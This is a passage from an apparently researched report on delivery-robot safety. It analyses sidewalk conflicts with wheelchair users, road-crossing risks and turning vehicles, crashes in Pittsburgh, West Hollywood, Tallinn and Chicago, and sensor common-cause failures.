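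The task was easier than it would be on a sidewalk because ceiling cameras tracked the diners and an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. Diners hardly noticed the first version of the robot, which had a laptop on top and a camera at about 90 cm, so the team gave it a body the size of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Most delivery robots are about knee-high, so pedestrians may fail to make room because they haven't seen the robot.

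The cooperative planner's more serious weakness on sidewalks is that it relies on people to move. Diners can step aside, but a wheelchair user between a wall and a curb may have nowhere to go, and a blind pedestrian may not know that the robot is there. The robot will drive towards them if its planner models them as cooperative, and freeze in front of them if it doesn't. To choose correctly, the robot must recognise who can move, which depends on detecting wheelchairs and other mobility aids.

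*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the usual definition of freezing covers only the extreme case, and that the same problem makes robots creep forward too timidly or merge too aggressively at lower densities. It cites an experiment in which performance worsened threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre. A sidewalk 2.5 metres wide reaches the lower of those densities with only five people on a ten-metre stretch. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a paper on guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge. FlowPilot's repeated stops in a narrow passage look like an example.

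### When there is no room to pass

On some sidewalks, the planner finds no path because none exists. The US Access Board's guidelines for new and altered public sidewalks require a clear width of at least 1.22 metres (48 inches). A wheelchair 0.70 metres wide and a robot 0.55 metres wide can't pass each other at that minimum, because together they take up 1.25 metres even with no clearance.

These widths are realistic. The robots in one of the Seoul districts studied in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (Cheon and Shin, 2025) measure about 73 by 55 cm. The smaller Kiwibot, which Pittsburgh tried in 2021, is about 45 cm wide. The Access Board allows a width of 76 cm for a stationary wheelchair, slightly more than the 70 cm used here. The table shows how much room is left in each case.

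| Clear width of sidewalk | 0.70 m wheelchair, 0.45 m robot | 0.70 m wheelchair, 0.55 m robot | 0.76 m wheelchair, 0.55 m robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 m | 7 cm | 3 cm too little | 9 cm too little |
| 1.52 m | 37 cm | 27 cm | 21 cm |
| 1.80 m | 65 cm | 55 cm | 49 cm |

When a robot and a wheelchair pass each other, the remaining sidewalk width is split into three gaps, one at each edge and one between them. On the narrowest sidewalk, even the small robot would leave about 2 cm per gap, too little for a person steering by hand to pass reliably. Someone on foot can turn sideways or briefly step off the curb, but a wheelchair user can do neither. Someone pushing a side-by-side double stroller, which is about as wide as a wheelchair, has much the same problem.

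One of the two therefore has to go back or leave the sidewalk, which is much easier for the robot. The guidelines require passing spaces 1.52 metres wide at least every 61 metres wherever the route is narrower than that, so the robot may have to retreat up to 61 metres. This takes about 73 seconds at 3 km/h, and returning at 6 km/h takes another 37. The wheelchair user can keep moving forward as the robot retreats, so nearly all the delay falls on the delivery. There will often be a driveway or shop entrance closer than the passing space, if the robot's software can recognise it as a place to wait.

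Curb ramps leave even less room to give way, because everyone who needs one has to use the same strip. The guidelines set the same minimum width of 1.22 metres for a ramp. A robot 0.55 metres wide, pressed against one side, leaves 0.67 metres, which is too narrow for the wheelchair, so the robot blocks the ramp wherever it stands. This delays a wheelchair user who is on the sidewalk and endangers one who is in the road.

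### Trapped in the road: Pittsburgh, 2019

In an article excerpted on the website of NCDJ, a centre for disability journalism, doctoral student Emily Ackerman describes crossing a busy four-lane street at the University of Pittsburgh in her power wheelchair and finding a Starship robot on the curb ramp she needed. The robot was waiting to cross in the other direction. In a passage quoted by Girma (2020), Ackerman says she panicked and climbed the curb beside the ramp, a painful manoeuvre that can leave a wheelchair stuck halfway up.

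In a tweet reproduced by Food On Demand, Ackerman explained that if the light changes before the robot detects a safe moment to cross, the person stays in the road while traffic starts to move. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reported that the university suspended testing the same day.

Starship's spokesman said the robots are supposed to wait behind the ramp and blamed a mapping error at that intersection, according to FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot*. Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus* that the robots returned on the Friday of the same week. Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* reports that testing resumed after Starship adjusted the software and full service began the following January.

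A mapping error may explain where the robot stood, but not why it stayed there as Ackerman approached. It also doesn't account for a complaint earlier that month from another wheelchair user, Alisa Grishman, who said a Starship robot had blocked her on a sidewalk, according to The Spoon. Anat Caspi, who directs a centre for accessible technology at the University of Washington, told FreightWaves that engineers are fairly good at making robots avoid collisions but have not taught them how to behave among people.

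The robot in Pittsburgh touched nobody, so a collision log would not record a problem. A rule that works well elsewhere can produce this outcome. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a woman in a wheelchair met a Kiwibot on a crosswalk during the 2021 trial and rated it "very safe" because it stops when something is in its way and doesn't move again until the other person has moved. She could go around it on an open crosswalk, but at a blocked ramp the same rule would create a deadlock, because the robot would wait for the person to move and the person couldn't move until the robot did.

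Girma, a Deafblind lawyer, had a similar but less dangerous encounter. She waited with her guide dog for a delivery robot to identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was.

### A sudden stop: West Hollywood, 2025

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood and tried to pass a Serve robot. According to KABC's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), he said that the robot kept blocking him, cut him off when he got past, stopped so that his scooter hit it, and then backed into him. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* reports that his scooter has malfunctioned since.

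Serve confirmed much of this in a statement. The company found that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead put the robot in Chaney's path. The robot then sensed a person close by and stopped completely, which Serve calls its fail-safe state. Chaney, who was accelerating to get around it, ran into it. The passages that Disability Scoop quotes don't address his claim that the robot backed into him. Some online commenters accused Chaney of staging the collision for money, which he denies.

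Chaney's description of a robot that blocked him wherever he moved resembles Siebinga's dance. The robot may have predicted which side he would pass on and moved to the other side to make room, just as he switched to that side himself. Each attempt to yield would then have put it in front of him again. Confirming this would require the robot's logs.

The robot's full stop made things worse because the scooter rider was so close behind. Suppose a scooter and a robot are both travelling at 6 km/h and can brake equally hard. If the rider takes one second to react, the scooter covers 1.7 metres before it begins to slow, so it will hit the robot if the gap was shorter than that when the robot braked. An accelerating scooter needs more room. Stopping protects people in front of a robot, but rolling forward and slowing gradually would be safer for someone close behind. A fail-safe rule that doesn't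 account for the person's position can't distinguish these two cases.

Serve said it would make improvements in response. Disability Scoop's account doesn't detail them or include test results, so it is hard to judge whether they would prevent a similar collision.

### Who gives way in practice

On real sidewalks, people do most of the giving way. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks observing delivery robots and the people around them in two districts of Seoul, mainly by walking alongside the robots. The robots had operated there for over 18 months, so their novelty had largely worn off. Pedestrians routinely stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robots kept to their course, a pattern Cheon and Shin call "robot privilege".

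When a person blocked the way, the robots sounded a horn or played a recording that announced a delivery and asked to pass. They quietly drove around dogs, parcels, signs and other robots. The robots could therefore make detours when their software didn't rely on the obstacle to respond. A person who can't step aside needs the same detour, but a robot that treats all people alike will sound its horn.

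In the busier district, office workers looking at their phones often failed to notice the knee-high robots until the last moment, which led to abrupt stops and near collisions. The robots stopped and honked frequently at lunchtime but moved smoothly at quieter hours. Cheon and Shin provide strong evidence of how encounters unfold, but they give no rates, so their evidence of how often encounters go wrong is weak. Company staff followed some of the robots and could take control, so the software may not have been responsible for everything the researchers saw.

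*Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in 117 TikTok videos from a November 2022 search. In the videos, there were 20 cases of people changing their path for a robot and eight of people stopping for one. Three people stepped off the sidewalk, two onto a lawn and one onto a driveway. An elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way around a robot. These counts don't measure how common such behaviour is, because people tend to film unusual events and the search terms included "lost" and "why".

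Researchers at Northern Arizona University filmed ten campus sites for a week and measured the time between one party leaving a point on the path and the other reaching it. They classed an interaction as dangerous if that gap was under 1.5 seconds. In 12 cases the gap was zero, which their paper *Got robot delivery?* describes as a collision. Most of the more serious conflicts on sidewalks occurred when a robot crossed in front of a pedestrian or overtook one.

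The word "dangerous" is too strong for many of these interactions. The measure comes from research on road traffic, and a person walks only about two metres in 1.5 seconds. People on busy streets routinely cross each other's paths at that distance. The comparison between sites is more informative because the same threshold applied everywhere. Sites with narrower sidewalks and more intersections had more interactions classed as dangerous, as expected from their geometry.

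Weinberg and colleagues watched Kiwibots in Pittsburgh for 25 hours over 16 visits and saw no collisions or near collisions. This is weak evidence of safety, because 25 hours is too short to rule out an average of one every nine hours, and the city had chosen quiet routes, many with wide sidewalks. Over the whole six-month trial, residents and operators reported 17 incidents, including one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer. In ten of them, people kicked the robot, overturned it or threw it into a dumpster.

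### Children, dogs and strollers

Children are drawn to stopped robots. In Pittsburgh, a Kiwibot stopped less than a metre from a mother and four children. The children gathered around it and blocked the sidewalk for over a minute while she tried to move them on. On another day, two boys pushed a stuck robot about 60 cm along the pavement, then ran to a second one and stood against it until an employee intervened. Stopping was the right response to a child at close range, but it also kept the child there, and a robot that only waits for children to leave may wait a long time. Restarting is also risky, because a child pressed against the front may be below the camera's view.

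A dog's reaction to a robot can put its owner in danger even when the robot does nothing unusual. Weinberg and colleagues saw a woman whose two small dogs barked and lunged at a robot. She stepped into the street to get them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. Another owner had to drag a frightened puppy past the robot. A planner that measures only the robot's distance from people would count both encounters as successful. To prevent such encounters, the robot would have to react to the dog from several metres away, for example by slowing down or moving to the far side of the sidewalk.

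There is much less evidence about strollers. A parent pushing a stroller can get around a robot only where the stroller can also go, and dropping its front wheels off a curb is awkward with a child inside. Wheelchair measurements are therefore the best available guide, although most single strollers are narrower.

### What wheelchair users want robots to do

For a 2024 study, researchers interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and eight robotics practitioners. They also held four design workshops that brought the two groups together. Ten of the 15 people with disabilities worried about having to back up, take another route or leave the sidewalk to let a robot pass. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. All 15 described curb ramps as irreplaceable, and 14 reacted badly to a picture of several robots on one sidewalk.

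Nine participants wanted robots to announce themselves when turning, changing speed or approaching. Several wanted a button or voice command that would make a robot leave the sidewalk, and two asked for a direct way to contact its operator. Others wanted a sign that the robot had recognised their wheelchair and would adapt to how it moves.

Three participants doubted that stopping would help them, because the robot might stop where they needed to go. Steering a manual wheelchair around it takes effort and precision. They wanted a clear path, so the robot would have to stop somewhere else.

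Participants disagreed about signals. Several liked voice messages because they could keep moving, but one feared that a robot would misunderstand accents. Another noted that an arrow for a left turn doesn't show who should go first. The participants responded to videos, pictures and hypothetical situations, so the study shows what they expect to need but not which design works best when a robot actually blocks the way.

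The practitioners explained why companies put off these requests. One engineer's employer ranked tasks by impact and effort, and if impact means the number of people affected, features for disabled people rank low. Training a driving policy on average error likewise gives little weight to situations that affect few people. Another practitioner said that many start-ups would run out of money if they did this work before building their first robot.

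### How well the proposed remedies work

The simplest remedy is for robots to wait away from curb ramps. This adds a few seconds to each crossing and prevents the worst outcome, a person trapped in the road. Starship already had this rule in 2019, but it failed because of a single map error. A safer design would also make a waiting robot move away whenever someone approaches from the street, without relying on the map. The robot also has to leave room to pass where it waits, because a robot stopped just behind the ramp on a 1.22-metre sidewalk still blocks a wheelchair user from leaving the road.

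Backing away works on sidewalks too narrow for passing, but only if the robot can detect what is behind it. Chaney's account of a robot backing into him shows the risk. A robot the size of those in Seoul could instead turn on the spot, within a circle about 0.91 metres across, and drive away forwards. In earlier experiments reviewed by Weinberg and colleagues, people didn't always understand why a robot backed off or moved out of the way, so a retreating robot may also need to give a signal.

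If the sidewalk is wide enough, the robot can avoid the conflict earlier. *Frozone* (2020) describes a planner that predicts which pedestrians are likely to make the robot freeze, marks the area around them and steers the robot away before it gets there. The planner is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre and doesn't assume that anyone will cooperate, so it suits people who can't step aside better than Trautman's method does. But *Frozone* acknowledges that freezing is hard to avoid in denser crowds unless people help. A detour is also impossible when the sidewalk has room for only one lane.

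There is more evidence for signals, although much of it concerns whether people understand or obey them. *L2B* (2020) proposes a robot that reduces freezing by addressing pedestrians to clear a path, and the horns and voices in Seoul did clear paths. This helps the robot get through, but a request to pass only adds pressure on a wheelchair user who has no room to move.

Signals that tell people what the robot will do are more useful, but test results differ on which form works best. Weinberg and colleagues cite one experiment in which people preferred text and detailed graphics to lights alone, and another in which flashing lights were easier to understand. Robots can also use signals to ask for help. Late in the Pittsburgh trial, a Kiwibot stuck in a grate sounded a siren and displayed a request for help, and a passer-by walked straight over and pushed it free with her foot. Asking for help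 gets a stuck robot out of the way faster, but only if someone nearby is able and willing to move it.

Limiting robots to wider sidewalks prevents the conflict without relying on detection, prediction or anyone's goodwill. A 0.76-metre wheelchair and a 0.55-metre robot need 1.76 metres to pass with 15 cm between them and on either side. The Northern Arizona results support a width rule, but only as a correlation, since narrow campus paths may differ from wide ones in other ways. Tan and Guan simulated 5,250 scenarios, based on 201 observed interactions, to compare separate robot lanes with rules for shared sidewalks. Their narrowest sidewalk is 1.8 metres wide, so the simulation doesn't cover sidewalks where a wheelchair and a robot can't pass each other.

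A width rule would also exclude many streets. In Pittsburgh, cracked pavement, overgrown trees and parked cars kept Kiwibots out of a key neighbourhood, according to Streetsblog California's *Pedestrian Delivery Robots Have a Lot of the Same Challenges as Pedestrians* (2022). Urban design professor Nico Larco told the site that many cities have sidewalks that are too narrow or lack ramps, which doesn't work for people either. Widening them would help wheelchair users whether or not robots arrive. Until a city does so, robots are most likely to trap someone on the streets where wheelchair users already have the least room.

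## Crossing roads: turning vehicles and traffic signals

On a sidewalk, a robot that is uncertain what to do can usually stop without hurting anyone. If it stops in the road, drivers may not see it, and a driver who brakes or swerves to avoid it can injure people who aren't near the robot. The robot therefore has to resolve most of its uncertainty before it leaves the curb.

### The steps of a crossing

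The robot first finds the curb ramp, usually with the help of its map, and waits where it leaves room for other people. Before setting off, it should check that the ramp on the far side is clear, because if a parked van or a group of people blocks it, the robot may have to wait in the road. That check is difficult from 12 metres away with a camera near the ground.

At a junction with signals, the robot finds the pedestrian signal in its camera image and reads the colour. A green signal may change before the robot finishes crossing. If the green phase lasts 12 seconds and the robot arrives after seven, it has five seconds left for a crossing that takes eight. The robot can avoid this problem by waiting for the signal to change from red to green, but the wait can last up to one full signal cycle. Some signals turn green for pedestrians only after someone presses a button, which most delivery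 robots can't do.

Next, the robot checks for traffic by estimating the distance and speed of every vehicle that could reach the crossing. It has to do this even when the pedestrian light is green, because drivers run red lights and turning traffic may have a green light at the same time.

A robot that has not yet entered a traffic lane can still stop or return to the curb. Once it is in a lane, leaving quickly is usually safer than stopping, so it should check for traffic before entering each lane and keep moving while in the lane. The crossing ends only when the whole robot has left the road and moved clear of the far ramp.

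### How large a gap in traffic the robot needs

The time a robot needs to cross a road is the road's width divided by the robot's speed, plus a safety margin. Crossing a 12-metre road at 1.5 m/s takes 8 seconds before the margin is added. In 8 seconds, a car travels about 44 metres at 20 km/h and about 111 metres at 50 km/h. With a margin of 2 seconds for a slow start, a bump or an error in the estimated speed, the faster car has to be at least 139 metres away when the robot sets off.

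At that distance, a car 1.8 metres wide spans only about 12 pixels in the image from a typical wide-angle camera (1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view). Radar helps because it measures speed directly, but parked cars and bends can hide an approaching vehicle from every sensor on a low robot. If the robot can see only 70 metres along the road, it can't rule out a car arriving in five seconds.

Where there is no signal, the robot has to wait for a long enough gap in traffic. If vehicles pass at random at an average rate of q per second and none stops, the average wait for a gap of t seconds is (e^(qt) − 1)/q − t. The table gives the results for a 10-second gap.

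| Vehicles per hour, both directions | Chance that the road is clear for the next 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 43% | 6 seconds |
| 600 | 19% | 16 seconds |
| 1,200 | 4% | 71 seconds |
| 1,800 | 0.7% | 285 seconds |

The safety margin makes robots wait much longer on busy roads. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, dropping the 2-second margin would cut the average wait from 71 seconds to 32, so a company whose robots are late has a reason to reduce the margin. Real traffic bunches up, leaving more long gaps than this formula assumes, but some roads may have none at rush hour.

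Stopping for a robot doesn't always end its wait. Rus.Postimees, an Estonian news site in Russian, advised drivers in 2020 that giving way to delivery robots was pointless, because a robot takes a long time to detect that a car has stopped and start moving. The robot's caution is reasonable, since a car that has slowed down may speed up again. But the driver loses patience and drives on, which teaches other drivers not to stop. In Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, police describe a robot stuck in snow at a crosswalk where no car had stopped for it. Officers eventually held up the traffic.

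### Why turning vehicles are hard to predict

When the pedestrian signal is green, traffic on the road the robot is crossing has a red light, but at many junctions drivers can still turn into that road. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning right often comes from behind the robot and then turns across its path. The robot needs good sensors at the back and sides to detect the car, and even then the car looks like through traffic until it slows down or signals.

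If the driver begins to turn 15 metres from the crossing at 20 km/h, the car arrives in 2.7 seconds. By then, a robot that set off as the turn began has travelled about 4 metres and is still in the road. To be safe without relying on the driver, the robot would have to treat every car within 44 metres on the parallel road as one that might turn. On a busy street, it would then miss most green signals.

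Right turns on red are harder still, because cars may move while facing a red signal. In The Guardian Nigeria's 2017 article *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks*, a Starship representative said the company's robots couldn't detect such turns. Starship's current software may well handle them.

When a long vehicle turns, its rear wheels follow a tighter curve than its front wheels. In a steady turn, if the front axle follows a circle of radius R and the axles are a distance L apart, the rear axle follows a circle of radius √(R² − L²). With R = 10 metres and L = 6 metres, typical of a city bus, the rear radius is 8 metres. The rear wheels pass up to 2 metres closer to the corner, so a robot can be clear of the front of the bus and still be in the path of its side.

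Drivers may also fail to see the robot. If a driver's eyes are 1.5 metres above the ground and the front edge of the bonnet is 2 metres ahead of them and 1.1 metres high, a robot 55 cm tall is completely hidden within about 2.75 metres of the front of the car. A standing adult would be visible from the waist up. Lights and a flag on a tall antenna should help, but they don't guarantee that a driver will stop. In late 2022, a car hit a Starship robot on a crosswalk in Tallinn and dragged it 20 metres, although the yellow lights along its body and antenna were on, according to Delfi's *Автомобиль наехал на пешеходном переходе на робота-курьера. Кто виноват?*.

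### Two collisions with turning vehicles in Tallinn

In September 2017, a car in Tallinn turned right and hit a Starship robot that was crossing on green. The driver hadn't noticed the robot, according to Delfi's *Video: Tallinā automobilis notriec preču piegādes robotu*, and a pedestrian set it back on its wheels. It had only a few scratches.

The robot had detected the car. Allan Martinson, then a Starship executive, said in Delfi's *Kristiines põrkasid kokku pakirobot ja auto, seaduse järgi oli robotil eesõigus* that it kept going because it had the right of way, and that the robots were trained not to cross in other situations. He was right about the law, because Estonia had added delivery robots to its traffic act that summer and drivers turning into a road had to give way to robots already crossing it.

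The robot therefore mispredicted what the driver would do, because its software treated a legal duty to yield as evidence that the driver would yield. A person crossing the road would normally also check whether the car was slowing down. The robot could do the same by waiting for a turning car to brake before entering the car's lane, but if drivers learn that robots always wait, fewer will brake for them.

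On 22 April 2020, a Starship robot drove into the side of a route 24 bus that was turning right from Akadeemia tee in the Mustamäe district. The bus driver told Rus.Postimees that the robot was waiting on the sidewalk and set off when about a third of the bus had passed. It hit the right wheel and bounced aside. Nobody was hurt. The driver said a company representative at first called such a collision impossible, but after watching the camera footage accepted that the robot had caused it.

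If the bus was 12 metres long and moving at 10 km/h, the remaining 8 metres would have taken another 2.9 seconds to pass. One possible cause is that the software tracked the front of the bus and treated the crossing as clear once the front had gone by. Another is that the cameras were too close to the plain side of the bus for the software to recognise it as a vehicle. In either case, a sensor that measured the distance to the nearest surface should have kept the robot at the curb, unless the software ignored its readings or the bus had not yet turned into the robot's path.

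### Tallinn, 26 October 2026

In the most serious of the Tallinn collisions, a Starship robot delivering for the platform Bolt drove onto a crosswalk against a red signal at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets, at about 6 p.m. on a Monday. According to *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, the driver of a city bus braked sharply to avoid the robot, and standing passengers fell over. The bus still hit the robot. The city's transport company, Tallinna Linnatransport (TLT), reported that up to nine people were injured.

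The bus driver and other road users confirmed that the signal was red, and Starship has explained why its robot misread it. The number of injuries is less certain. According to Infobae, a camera inside the bus recorded people falling. But TLT board member Andrei Novikov said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that nobody on board asked for an ambulance when the driver offered to call one. The bus continued on its route, and TLT later received a health complaint from one passenger. The injuries were probably minor, though people may notice them only hours after a fall.

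Accounts of the outside video differ on what the robot did on the crosswalk. La Nación's *Un colectivo chocó con un robot repartidor y varios pasajeros resultaron heridos* describes it braking twice and being hit at the second stop, while Infobae describes it crossing in front of the bus without stopping. The difference affects what needs to be fixed. If the robot braked because it had detected the bus, better detection might not have helped, because its fallback was to stop in the bus's path.

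The passengers fell because of the braking, not the impact. Suppose a bus is moving at 30 km/h and its driver takes one second to react. The bus needs about 31 metres to stop if the driver brakes gently at 1.5 m/s², and about 15 metres if the driver brakes hard at 5 m/s². If a robot appears between 15 and 31 metres ahead, the driver can avoid it only by braking hard enough to endanger standing passengers. Novikov said that it was dark and that the driver may not have been able to tell whether the object was a robot, an animal or a cyclist. He believed harder braking would have had much worse consequences.

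### Starship's explanation

According to El Cronista, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave several causes. It was dark, and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot. The pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood, which made them harder to tell apart. The robot's light sensor wasn't working properly. No vehicle was approaching, which may also have influenced the robot's decision to cross.

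La Nación describes the sensor fault as a problem with the robot's sensitivity to light, which could mean a broken part or a camera setting that made bright lamps blur together. A broken part would affect one robot until someone replaced it, but a bad setting could affect the whole fleet.

The statement that no vehicle was approaching should also be read with care, because a bus arrived while the robot was still crossing. If the bus was travelling at 30 km/h and reached the crosswalk 6 seconds after the robot set off, it was 50 metres away when the robot started. It may have been out of sight or too far away for the robot to detect in the dark. The robot would then have been correct that it detected no vehicle, but that wouldn't mean the road would stay clear for the whole crossing.

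### Whether the robot fled

After the collision, Novikov told ERR that the robot "fled, if one can say so", and TLT said that leaving the scene of an accident without meeting legal obligations could be an offence. Aaviksoo denied that the robot had left. According to ERR's *Starship plaanib pakirobotite ohutuse parandamiseks tarkvaramuudatusi*, he said it contacted Starship's support team, whose task was to get it out of traffic, and then waited at the roadside for about ten minutes. The team considered the matter settled because the bus had driven away and they could detect no police or rescue vehicles.

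The two accounts are mostly compatible. A robot that drives off the crosswalk and later leaves would seem to people on the bus to be fleeing, and the bus itself left before the police came. Moving the robot out of the road was sensible. The more important failure may have been that the support team didn't learn about the falls inside the bus, which a knee-high robot's cameras could hardly have shown.

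Maria Pashkevich of the Estonian Transport Administration told ERR News that after an accident, the operator must make sure that the robot stops and endangers nobody. The operator must also notify the emergency services if they can tell, for example through a camera, that someone is hurt. An operator who can't see the injured people may therefore have no duty to report the injuries. A safer procedure would be to call the bus company after any contact with a bus.

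Starship contacted the police and opened an internal inquiry, according to Rhein-Zeitung (2026), and TLT filed a police report. Aaviksoo promised to share the inquiry's results with the police and the public. He said the improvements would be mainly in software, but gave no details that would let anyone judge them. In late November, The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, still relied on press reports and linked no document from a regulator or court, so Starship's explanation remains the company's own account.

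### How ordinary conditions became a rare one

The outside conditions Aaviksoo listed are all common. Robots often drive after dark, cities have many lit billboards, and roads are often briefly empty. These conditions became dangerous when they combined with a sensor fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of crossings happen in the dark, half have no vehicle in view at the start, one in 1,000 involves a robot with a faulty light sensor, and one in 1,000 is at a junction where a billboard stands behind aligned signals. If these conditions are independent, they coincide once in 5 million crossings. Starship reports 125,000 crossings a day, so its fleet would meet this combination about every 40 days.

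At a junction with such a billboard, one of the four conditions is always present, so the other three coincide once in 5,000 crossings. The more than 4,000 successful crossings of this junction that Aaviksoo cited to the press would then be unsurprising. The risk is even higher for a robot with a faulty sensor, which meets all four conditions every time it reaches that junction on a dark, quiet evening. A test that found the fault before the robot left its depot would prevent this combination, even if no one had anticipated the billboard.

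Estonia's clocks had gone back the day before, which may also have mattered. The previous Friday, 6 p.m. had been close to sunset, but now it was more than an hour after. Starship's robots had already driven through many dark winters, but the clock change altered the lighting on every early-evening route from one day to the next, while the customers, traffic and delivery times stayed the same.

Aaviksoo's remark about the empty road points to a possible design error. Checking for traffic is supposed to protect the robot when it misreads a signal. This protection fails if the software also uses an empty road as evidence that the signal is green.

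For example, suppose a robot crosses when it is at least 90% sure that the signal is green. It starts with even odds, and a blurred image that is twice as likely under green as under red raises them to 2 to 1, or 67%, so the robot waits. If the software also assumes that an empty road is five times as likely under green, the odds become 10 to 1, or 91%, and the robot crosses. If a bus is hidden from view, the robot then wrongly treats the road as empty and also becomes more confident that the signal is green. Aaviksoo's remark doesn't establish that Starship's software works this way, but any robot that combines evidence in a single score can make this error. A robot can avoid the error by requiring a clear green signal and a clear road separately.

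### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to map the exact position of each signal. The robot calculates where the pedestrian signal should appear in its image and ignores lights elsewhere, which rules out most billboards and shop signs. The method needs few further resources once staff have mapped a junction, but it depends on precise estimates of the robot's position and heading. A heading error of 2 degrees moves the expected position of a signal 15 metres away by about half a metre, enough to make the robot select the wrong lamp.

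Mapping wouldn't fully solve the problem in Tallinn, where the signals and the billboard appeared in almost the same place. The robot could instead move sideways to separate them in its view. If one signal is 15 metres away and another is 25 metres away directly behind it, moving one metre separates them by about 1.5 degrees, or 26 pixels with the camera described above. Waiting to see the signal change from red to green would also help, since a billboard is unlikely to show the same change, although a vehicle signal in the same line of sight could.

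Signals sent by radio can be read without a camera. The junction's controller broadcasts the state of each signal and the time until it changes, so darkness and billboards have no effect, and the robot can tell whether it has the 8 seconds it needs. For misread signals, this is the best of the four remedies. However, the city has to install and maintain a transmitter at each junction, and someone has to match each broadcast signal to the right crosswalk. A mismatch could send every robot across on red, so the robot should still compare the broadcast with its camera image and wait if they disagree.

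Mapping and radio do little about turning vehicles. In the 2017 collision, the robot's signal was green, so reading it more reliably would not have prevented the crash.

Avoiding a junction deals with both problems. Starship changed its routes to exclude the Luise and Tehnika junction during its inquiry, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026). A company can do this within hours without new technology. But excluding one junction after a collision leaves similar junctions in use. Starship could search its recordings for other places where the software's reading of a signal flickers or becomes less certain after dark. It could also prefer junctions where all vehicles stop while pedestrians cross. Detours make trips longer, and replacing one difficult crossing with three easier ones is safer only if the three together carry less risk.

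Human approval would help most with unusual scenes. A remote operator would probably recognise an advertisement, and could notice a driver who was about to turn. But an operator sees only what the cameras send, and an approval goes out of date quickly. If the video delay and the decision together take 3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h moves 42 metres between the camera capturing the image and the robot starting to move, so the robot still needs to check traffic itself after the operator approves.

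People also misjudge junctions over a video link. In July 2026, a remotely driven taxi in Tallinn stopped at a red light, then drove through the intersection and hit a vehicle in a bus lane whose driver's view of the taxi was blocked by other traffic. The taxi company, Bliq, attributed the crash to human error, according to bne IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas*. Driving a taxi is harder than approving a robot's crossing, so the crash is only weak evidence about how often approvals would go wrong.

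Aaviksoo told ERR News that constant monitoring of several thousand robots is neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. Robots could request approval only when their software has low confidence in a decision, which would require far fewer people. This works if the software can detect its own uncertainty. If the software in the Tallinn robot had high confidence that the signal was green, the robot would have crossed without requesting approval.

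## Backups: redundant sensors, novelty detection and remote operators

When a robot's detector or driving policy makes a mistake, another part of the system may still prevent a collision. A second sensor can detect an obstacle that the camera missed, a novelty detector can flag a scene unlike the training data, and a remote operator can take over. These backups provide much less protection than they seem to if they fail under the same conditions as the main system, which is common in edge cases.

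### Why several sensors can miss the same obstacle

Redundant sensors observe the same space in different ways, and in the simplest design the robot stops if any of them detects something in its path. If each of three sensors misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same obstacle is 0.01³, or one in a million.

Suppose three sensors each have a 1% chance of a miss, and 10% of each sensor's misses come from causes that affect all three at once, such as a splash of mud, a power fault or a bug in the software that combines their readings. These shared misses have a probability of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The remaining misses, if independent, coincide with a probability of 0.009³, less than one in a million, so the total is still about one in 1,000. The three sensors together therefore miss about a tenth as often as one sensor alone.

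Engineers call this common-cause failure. A fourth sensor with the same weakness would hardly change the combined miss rate, and halving every sensor's miss rate would only halve it. Reducing the shared portion of misses from 10% to 1% would cut the combined rate to about one in 10,000.

Sensors can also fail together without any single event disabling them. If one obstacle in 500 is clean glass and each of three sensors independently misses half of all panes, all three will miss the same pane one time in eight, or one obstacle in 4,000. This can happen even if glass accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's misses. Tests on ordinary obstacles would not reveal the problem.

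Engineers can instead require two of the three sensors to agree, which prevents many needless stops. If the sensors miss obstacles independently, a robot following this rule would miss about 3 obstacles in 10,000. It would also miss every obstacle that only one sensor can detect. If a sensor develops a fault like the one in Tallinn, the robot can lose a layer of protection without anyone noticing, so it needs to test each sensor regularly.

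### Two bus shelters in Chicago

On Sunday 22 March 2026, a Serve robot smashed the glass side of a bus shelter near North Racine and West Grand avenues in Chicago. Two days later, a Coco robot broke through another shelter at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. A business owner whose security camera filmed the first crash said it happened on Sunday, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*, though some reports, including one by Popular Science, date it to Monday 23 March. Serve said it had received no reports of injuries, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026).

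Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed at the same moment, according to a news story that GRASP Lab republished. He described the company's design as "Swiss cheese", meaning layers with holes in different places, so that one sensor normally catches what another misses. Video from the robot's camera showed that the glass was hard to see. Vijay Kumar suspects that changes in lighting and reflections contributed, but said it was hard to know.

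Kashani did not name the three sensors, which makes the failure hard to interpret. Sensors that rely on light can all miss clean glass. If one of the three used ultrasound, transparency alone probably doesn't explain the crash. The fault may lie in that sensor's aim or range, or in how the software handled its echo.

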